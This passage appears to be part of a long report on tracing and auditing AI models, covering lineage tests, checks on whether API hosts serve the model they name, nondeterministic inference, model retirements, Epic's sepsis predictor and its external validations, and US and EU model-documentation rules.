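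The tester gives the same unfinished texts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models that serve as controls. The tester records the next token each model predicts for each text, then counts how often the suspect agrees with the parent and with each control. Some agreement is inevitable because any decent model will finish a common phrase the same way. The suspect counts as derived from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

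Suppose, for illustration, that the suspect agrees with the parent on 620 of 1,000 texts and with the closest control on 540. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the parent's favour only about once in 6,000 tries, so the tester would report a relationship.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the models that the test called derived were derived, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models. The first figure would be lower for a buyer who checked a product against a long list of unlikely parents, because there would be more chances for a false alarm and fewer real matches.

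The choice of controls is the weak point. If the suspect and the supposed parent both specialise in code and none of the controls do, the two may agree unusually often because they learned from similar material. Training on another model's answers could have the same effect. Heavy further training can also make a real descendant differ so much from its parent that the two agree no more often than the controls do.

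Composer 2 would be a hard case, and a negative result would mean very little. The models in the study had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, while K2.5 has about 1 trillion, and Cursor's added training was extensive. Customers also can't send Composer 2 a bare sentence to finish, because Cursor adds a system message, tool descriptions and information about recent files to each request. A fair comparison would make the same additions to requests sent to K2.5 and the controls, but even then the same model can answer differently on different hosts.

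The weight test would be much more reliable here, and it would not require Cursor to publish anything. K2.5's weights are public, and Fireworks received updated copies of Composer 2's weights throughout its reinforcement learning. Cursor could let an auditor compare the two privately and report only the result.

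## Kimi K2: one model served by many hosts

Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a host, Fireworks AI, and many other companies use Kimi models in the same way. Moonshot publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a Kimi model and sell access to it. Customers tend to choose a host by price and speed, but hosts can also differ in how well the same model works. In 2025 Moonshot compared hosts' versions of Kimi K2, the model before K2.5, with its own and found that some worked much worse.

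### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

Moonshot AI designed Kimi K2 for agent work, in which a model calls tools such as a web search. The model has to write each tool's name and inputs in an exact format, or the surrounding software can't carry out the call. Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after users complained about failed calls. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

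The test has two measures. Format accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that fit the required format. Trigger similarity shows whether the host's version calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's:

similarity = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

For example, the model called a tool on 1,274 requests through Moonshot's API and on 1,325 when run on vLLM, free software that many hosts use. About 1,086 requests led to a tool call on both, which gives a similarity of 83.6 percent. A score of 100 percent is unrealistic because the model's answers are partly random. Moonshot's own API averaged 84 percent in repeat tests, so the company set the pass mark at 80 percent.

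These are some of the results from November 15, 2025, for the September version of Kimi K2.

| Host or software | Requests with a tool call | Format accuracy (percent) | Trigger similarity (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100 | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100 | At least 80 |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100 | At least 80 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0 | At least 80 |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0 | At least 80 |
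| Groq | 1,042 | 100 | 69.5 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5 | 50.6 |

Together's version called tools about as often as Moonshot's, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. Groq's version made only well-formed calls, but it often called tools on different requests than Moonshot's did. A customer who checked only when the model called tools, or only whether the calls were well formed, could easily have picked the wrong host.

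A host's result for one model is also a poor guide to its result for another. On Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, DeepInfra's format accuracy was 86.9 percent and Together's was 84.6 percent. The model called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests when served by another host, Chutes, and on 1,958 when served through Moonshot's API.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own API as the standard, so it has an interest in the outcome. Format accuracy is harder to bias than similarity, because a call either fits the format or doesn't. Moonshot also published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can rerun much of the test.

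### Causes outside the weights

The clearest explanation for the differences comes from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an engineer's attempts to match Moonshot's results with vLLM. In the first attempt, the model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's API. The engineer found three faults, all in the software around the model.

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just carried on with the conversation as plain text. Moonshot's conversation template had not declared the relevant setting explicitly, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons.
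- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template then pasted the list into the prompt, brackets and all.
- The model sometimes labelled a call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", usually because it was copying labels from earlier in the conversation. vLLM then threw away the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's results table, or 971 according to its text. Another 318 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can choose. The API also rewrites old labels into the correct form before passing them to the model. Neither step is part of the weights, so a host could download the right file, confirm its hash and still sell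 a worse service.

This probably explains several of the low scores in November. Four hosts, including Together, had a format accuracy of 72 or 73 percent, close to the 76 percent for vLLM and 73 percent for SGLang, a similar program. These hosts may well have been running one of those programs without an equivalent of the Enforcer.

Moonshot now advises hosts to use the corrected files, rewrite the labels and restrict the output to valid calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores that users had reported to the wrong sampling settings, which Moonshot's API now rejects in thinking mode. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it also replaced the original test with a broader set of six. One uses long mathematics problems to expose faults that short questions miss, such as damage from compressing the weights. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to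 new models so that they can find problems before customers do, and plans a public leaderboard. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, so most customers will have to rely on the leaderboard or run a small part of the set.

### Testing whether a host serves the model it names

Moonshot's test requires a trusted API to compare against and a task with a checkable format. A more general test compares the distribution of a host's answers with the distribution from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test of this kind that works on any text.

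Suppose an auditor asks each version ten times for a random number between 1 and 100. The auditor's copy answers 42 seven times, 37 twice and 57 once. The host's version answers 42 once, 37 twice and 57 seven times. The auditor then counts how many pairs of answers match. Each set of ten answers contains 45 pairs, of which 22 match. Pairing every answer from one set with every answer from the other gives 100 pairs, of which only 18 match.

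distance = 22/45 + 22/45 − 2 × 18/100 ≈ 0.62

If one model had produced both sets, matches would be about as common across the sets as within them, and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 0.62 could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all 20 answers, splits them into two new sets of ten and recalculates the distance. Only about one shuffle in 180 gives a distance this large, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the two versions differ.

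Gao and colleagues collected about ten longer answers for each of 20 to 25 prompts and compared them position by position. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's service for one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, even though the test accepted a common form of mild compression. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed.

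In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and the like in four languages, because models are consistently bad at being random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times Bruckner asked it in English for a number up to 100. On Bruckner's scale, the typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two hosts of the same model, and 0.46 between different models.

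In 10 of the 34 pairs of hosts, the hosts were further apart than the closest 5 percent of different-model pairs. Bruckner says these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result for some of them. For example, GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure were 0.39 apart, less than the 0.46 typical of different models. But two hosts' versions of a small Llama model were 0.72 apart, well above that.

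A difference doesn't prove that a host is cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts choose their own default temperature, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A dishonest host might also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was designed to detect. TokenRhythm's researchers adjusted that test and Gao's to tolerate the range of honest settings. In the setups they tried, neither could then detect a host that sent 10 percent of 200 requests to another model.

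Their own method uses the auditor's copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers alike, such as one caused by a different temperature, and then counts the answers that are still very improbable. At the same 10 percent, it caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. In the other three, the substitute was an older version of the same model, and the method caught it 42, 33 and 0 percent of the time. A host that passes such a test may therefore still be substituting a closely related model. The false alarm rate was no more than 6.9 percent for any of 26 apparently honest endpoints.

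The problem is worse among unofficial resellers, which claim to offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. The identity check is probabilistic and can't prove which model a reseller was running, but a gap of about 47 points would ruin most studies whatever the cause.

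### Why identical requests get different answers

Even an honest host with the right weights and settings can give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token at random, favouring those that the model scores highly. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, but answers often still vary, although many developers expect them to be repeatable.

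In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published an experiment on the cause. The lab generated 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different ones, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post on the same experiment, adds that all 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with one token and eight with another.

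Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1.

A model scores each possible next token by computing long sums. For efficiency, a host processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the chip may divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. This changes the rounding and therefore, very slightly, the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything it writes after that may be different too. In a passage that Willison quotes, the lab writes that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

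A different batch size doesn't always change a model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran the same prompt alone and in four kinds of batch on a small Qwen model. The answer changed only in a batch of eight, at token 58.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the routines that do the sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The developers of SGLang built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced 18 different answers and the new mode produced the same answer every time. Their version can also repeat random sampling exactly if the user supplies a seed.

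A commercial host may lose more speed than these slowdowns suggest, because its customers share batches. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* proposes a faster method, which generates text at full speed, then checks only the requests that need to be repeatable and redoes them where necessary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. That seems right, but only the server's operator can solve it. A buyer who runs downloaded weights can switch on SGLang's repeatable mode if it supports the model, while an API customer depends on the host to offer something similar.

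### Silent updates and retired models

The model behind a name can also change. A short name such as "gpt-5-mini" is an alias for a dated version, in this case the one from August 7, 2025, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*. If the vendor points the alias at a newer version, customers get a different model without changing their code. Using the dated name avoids this, but the vendor may still change the serving software, and the Kimi results show how much that can matter.

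Hardly anyone checks for such changes, because most tests cost too much to repeat regularly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that costs about a thousandth as much. It requests a single token and records the probabilities that the API reports for the possible choices. These probabilities vary between requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it works only with APIs that report probabilities, and many return only text.

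Retirement is easier to notice, and its consequences are worse. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers on arXiv that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Some may not have depended on the model, but the search also missed papers that used Codex without naming it in the abstract. Nobody outside OpenAI had the weights, so users couldn't run the model themselves, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* noted.

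OpenAI suggested switching to GPT-3.5. This didn't help anyone check a published result, because a different score could come from either the new model or a mistake in the paper. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for access to Codex, but only for a limited and unspecified time. Once that access ended, outsiders could no longer rerun experiments that relied on Codex, even carefully documented ones.

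Vendors now give more warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released Claude models, though retirement dates may differ on cloud platforms (*Model deprecations*).

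OpenAI hasn't always kept to its own minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months' notice for what appear to be generally available models. Its list of retirements doesn't include a reason. Buyers who depend on one version should have the notice period written into their contract.

Even six months is short compared with the life of a research paper. OpenAI's first version of GPT-5, dated August 7, 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026, 16 months later. If a study took a year to get through peer review, readers would have only a few months to test the same model again. Fine-tuned models disappear along with their base models. After January 6, 2027, OpenAI's existing customers also won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, so they won't be able to repeat earlier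 ones there.

Anthropic has gone further in preserving old models by committing to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, which would be very useful if someone disputed an important result, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to use the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which covers a model retired in January 2026, lists limits on research among the downsides of retirement.

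### What researchers should record

The 2025 guidelines for software-engineering studies that use language models require authors to report the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the experiment, and to publish their prompts. These details would be nearly enough if every host ran a model the same way. But "Kimi K2, September version, temperature 0.6" describes both a service that made no formatting errors and one that got more than a quarter of its tool calls wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend that authors also disclose which endpoint they used and, where feasible, verify that it serves the model it claims to. The Kimi results support extending this advice to ordinary commercial hosts.

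Authors who use a router, a service that passes requests to various hosts, need to record the host for each request. Bruckner set a good example by saving the exact text of each of the 326,047 responses, along with the time, the host, the model name the host reported and the number of tokens. Anyone can use these files to recalculate the distances or apply a stricter threshold, and a host that objects to its result can check the underlying answers.

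Saved inputs and outputs remain useful after a model is retired. Other researchers can use them to correct a scoring mistake or answer a new question. If the authors saved enough answers per prompt, Gao's test can compare them with fresh ones to see whether a service has changed. For open-weight models, an auditor could also apply a method like TokenRhythm's to the saved text years later to look for signs that the host had used a different model.

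But readers can't use a saved file to test new prompts. If they suspect that a result depended on the wording of the questions, they have to reword the questions and run the same model again. A single saved answer per question also doesn't show how much the answers would have varied, so authors should save several. The file leaves out anything the host didn't disclose, such as a hidden system prompt, a rewritten label or the batch size.

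## Epic's sepsis model: buying a predictor without its documentation

Someone who doubts a host's version of Kimi K2 can download the weights and compare the two, but hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could run it only inside Epic's software and had no full account of how Epic had made it. Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its model warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test in which it did much worse than Epic had reported.

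### How hospitals received the model

The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. It multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are facts such as a temperature or a laboratory result, and the b's are the coefficients the developer obtains by training. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's software recalculated every patient's score every 15 minutes.

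A model like this would be easy to share, because anyone with the coefficients and exact input definitions could run it on another hospital's records. But Epic kept it proprietary and gave customers a "model brief". *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compares this document to the leaflet in a drug package. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) says that clinicians could hover over a score to see which inputs it used, that customers could get details of the model's development, and that each hospital could use a "validation utility" to measure the model's performance on its own patients. Each hospital also chose the score that would trigger an alert.

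Outsiders mostly saw the model's performance figures second-hand. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* repeats some from an Epic report. With the threshold at 4 percent, 16 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, and at 40 percent, half did. Among patients below the threshold, 93 percent were free of sepsis at the lower setting and 97 percent at the higher one. The last two figures look reversed, because a higher threshold should leave more septic patients below it. The magazine may have swapped them, but a reader would need Epic's counts to find out.

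### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7 percent) involved sepsis.

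Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The researchers got 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The researchers also tested an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, catching 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missing 1,709. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases, so there would have been about 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

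The researchers didn't measure whether the model harmed anyone. Clinicians may have recognised sepsis on their own in many of the cases it missed. The model could cause harm if staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance, or get so many false alerts that they start ignoring them.

Epic disputed the findings. In the statement Jercich quotes, it objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed, and said customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

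The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. Tuning would not have helped much either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version's coefficients as static, so a hospital could change when the alert went off and how staff responded, but not how the model ranked patients.

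### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the difference to two of Epic's choices. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, using only the cases they had recognised.

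*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible cause, the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Suppose a patient scores 3 all night, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 8:00, and the order raises the score to 9 at 8:15. An evaluator who takes the highest score of the whole stay will record a success, even though the 8:15 alert would be useless to a doctor who already suspected sepsis. An evaluator who counts only the scores up to 8:00 will record a miss.

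Later tests suggest that the timing of predictions matters a great deal. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study in which the model performed worse when the researchers counted only its earlier predictions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers about 146,000 encounters in two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, and the median lead time of its alerts was zero minutes.

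But definitions and timing may not explain the whole gap, because the same model does better at some hospitals than at others. When Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the original version at four health systems with one definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That range is as wide as the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, earlier outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUC of 0.65 from three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients. Michigan's result was therefore fairly typical, but another hospital couldn't have assumed it would get the same.

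Singh doesn't think Epic made an error in its analysis. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said. A decision record could have helped buyers by giving Epic's reasons for using billing codes and the results under a clinical definition. Epic may have chosen the codes because they were available for every patient. Its public replies to the study don't explain the choice.

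### What was missing from the model briefs

Epic disclosed its definition of sepsis to customers. Lu and colleagues found that every brief they checked defined the outcome the model predicts. In March 2021 they obtained the briefs for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models, including the sepsis model. They combined 15 published reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items, and four reviewers independently marked whether each brief contained each item that applied to it. A fifth person settled disagreements.

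The typical brief contained 39 percent of the applicable items, and the range was 31 to 47 percent.

| Information | Share of applicable briefs that included it (percent) |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model predicts | 100 |
| How clinicians should use the model | 100 |
| AUC | 100 |
| How Epic handled missing data | 50 |
| Version of the model | 45 |
| Plan and data for testing at other sites | 33 |
| Performance by subgroup | 33 |
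| How people labelled the outcomes | 27 |
| Coefficients, or a map of influential inputs | 8 |
| Margin of error for the performance figures | 0 |
| Enough information to reproduce the model | 0 |

The overall figure of 39 percent is hard to interpret. No single guideline includes anything close to 220 items, and 77 of the items each appear in only one guideline. On the other hand, the reviewers resolved doubts in Epic's favor, even giving credit for describing tests in a new setting when a brief only told the customer to contact a support representative. The individual items are more informative. For example, if a brief doesn't identify the model's version, a hospital can't be sure that a published test applies to the model it is running.

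The briefs described in detail what the model was for and how well it had performed for Epic, but gave much less information that would help a buyer judge whether it would perform as well elsewhere. Lu and colleagues suggest that Epic may have withheld items such as coefficients to protect its intellectual property. That can't explain all the gaps, because Epic added margins of error, its method for filling in missing data and more detail about its algorithms after its data scientists discussed a draft of the audit with the researchers. The sepsis brief also covered only 47 percent of the applicable items from Mitchell and colleagues' model card proposal, many of which wouldn't reveal how to copy a model.

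### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It is trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs, and hospitals can adapt it to their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had already adapted it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model would flag 60 percent of sepsis cases.

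| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged encounters with sepsis (percent) | Sepsis cases left out (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 | 30.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 | 15.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 | 9.8 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 | 20.0 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but 74 to 87 percent of the encounters it flagged, depending on the site, didn't involve sepsis. One hospital also can't safely copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

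The last column shows a serious limitation. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available yet. The researchers therefore had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up nearly a third of all cases at Michigan. The AUC doesn't cover these patients, and a hospital with a slow laboratory would have more of them. The results may also overstate the model's performance because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of how the researchers identified sepsis. This effect was probably small, since they found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced.

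This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the outside test. But the researchers' cited source for them is a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees, which other buyers can't consult.

Local training means that two hospitals with "version 2" may have different models, and Epic's brief can't fully describe either of them. Each hospital therefore needs to record which patients it used for training, when it trained the model and which threshold it chose. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

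### Source attributes under HTI-1

In January 2024, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a rule, HTI-1, that made vendors disclose more about such tools (Federal Register, 2024). ONC runs the certification programme for health records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes", which ONC also called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list:

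- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data used to train it
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

This would have filled several of the gaps Lu and colleagues found, especially on outside testing and monitoring. It would not have let anyone reproduce a model, because that requires the training data itself as well as a description of it.

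The duty to provide the information applied to tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital may also use tools from other sources, such as another health system, an independent developer or a medical publisher. For these, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the certified software had to let selected users write or revise the source attributes. A hospital could therefore keep all its records in one place, but it first had to get the information from the supplier. The software also had to let users export feedback about a tool, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This could help a later evaluation by showing what staff did after each alert.

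### The decision to withdraw the requirement

The model card requirement will have lasted less than two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven others, including the one that contained the model card. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back its plans and removed only 14 criteria. The rule still dropped the model card and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, effective December 28.

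ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that responsibility for safe algorithms belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's parent department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that this figure covers all of HTI-5, so we can't use it to determine what the cards cost. Vendors have already written cards for their existing tools, so keeping the requirement would probably have cost less than introducing it did.

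Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were always the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good reply to ONC's first argument, about clinicians, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about validation methods, and by then the hospital has already bought the tool. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. We can't tell from either argument how often purchasing and safety staff used the cards, or whether a card ever changed a decision.

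The sepsis model is evidence for both sides. Researchers exposed its weakness by testing it on patients, and a card that repeated Epic's AUC would have been falsely reassuring. But Michigan has the staff and data of a research hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally. A hospital that can't run its own test depends more on what the vendor discloses. If a card stated that nobody outside the company had tested the tool, that hospital would at least have a reason to wait.

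After December 28, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes at purchase and again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system can probably insist on this more easily than a small one. Unlike the federal rule, a contract can also cover an independent supplier's tool that doesn't come with certified software.

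## The EU documentation form: what developers building on a model may ask

US hospitals are about to lose their federal model cards, but companies in the European Union that build on other companies' models recently gained a legal right to some documentation. The right comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products. The right would not have helped Epic's customers, because a model that only predicts sepsis isn't general-purpose, and a hospital that uses a finished product isn't building on the model inside it.

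Article 53 of the Act gives the vendor of a general-purpose model four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The vendor must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give certain information to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules have applied to models new to the EU market since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

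### What the form contains and who sees it

The Act only outlines the documentation. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), a voluntary code that vendors can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories must document every item in the *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use their own layout. Tick boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The word counts below are recommended lengths.

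| Subject | What downstream developers receive | What only authorities may request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, versions, release dates; any general-purpose models the vendor modified to make this one | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash |
| Design | Type of architecture (20 words); a range for the number of parameters | Main design choices and the reasons for them (100 words); the exact number of parameters |
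| Use | Intended uses; type of licence; required hardware and software; list of any data or code the vendor makes available | Link to the licence itself |
| Training | Nothing | Stages and techniques (400 words); how and why the vendor made key choices (200 words) |
| Data | Types, such as text or images; categories of source; how the vendor cleaned and processed it (300 words) | How the vendor obtained and selected it (300 words); amount; subjects, languages and regions; checks for illegal content and bias |
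| Computing | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy |

The most useful field for tracing lineage is "model dependencies", where a vendor that has modified another general-purpose model gives its name and version. Downstream developers receive this field, so a form for Composer 2 would have had to list Kimi K2.5. The field doesn't cover models that a vendor used only to write training data. Those belong in the account of how the vendor obtained its data, which goes only to authorities. A developer worried about subliminal learning would therefore have to ask separately which models wrote the training examples.

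The hash also goes only to authorities, which is odd. A developer who downloads a model can compute its hash, but needs the vendor's hash to show that they downloaded the right file. A hash seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. The Code encourages vendors to consider publishing information from the form, and the hash would be an easy item to start with.

Vendors have a better case for withholding the reasons behind design choices, because downstream developers such as Cursor may also be competitors. But 200 words is very little space for explaining all the key choices in training a model. Marin's account of its switch to QK-Norm alone would not fit. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure rules do little for accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. The form partly addresses this by making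 vendors write down some of their reasons, but developers building on the model can't read them.

The form also has no field for test results, which were the main part of the original model card. It gives developers less than the Act seems to promise. Annex XII of the Act (reproduced on the European Commission's help site) lists the "number of parameters" among the things developers should receive, but the form gives them only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. A developer who needs the exact number, perhaps to estimate hardware costs, could cite the annex.

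### Follow-up questions and older versions

Downstream developers can ask a signatory for more than the form contains. According to Oliver and Bommasani, the developer must need the information both to understand the model's capabilities and limits for its own product and to comply with the Act. The signatory should answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. It can protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

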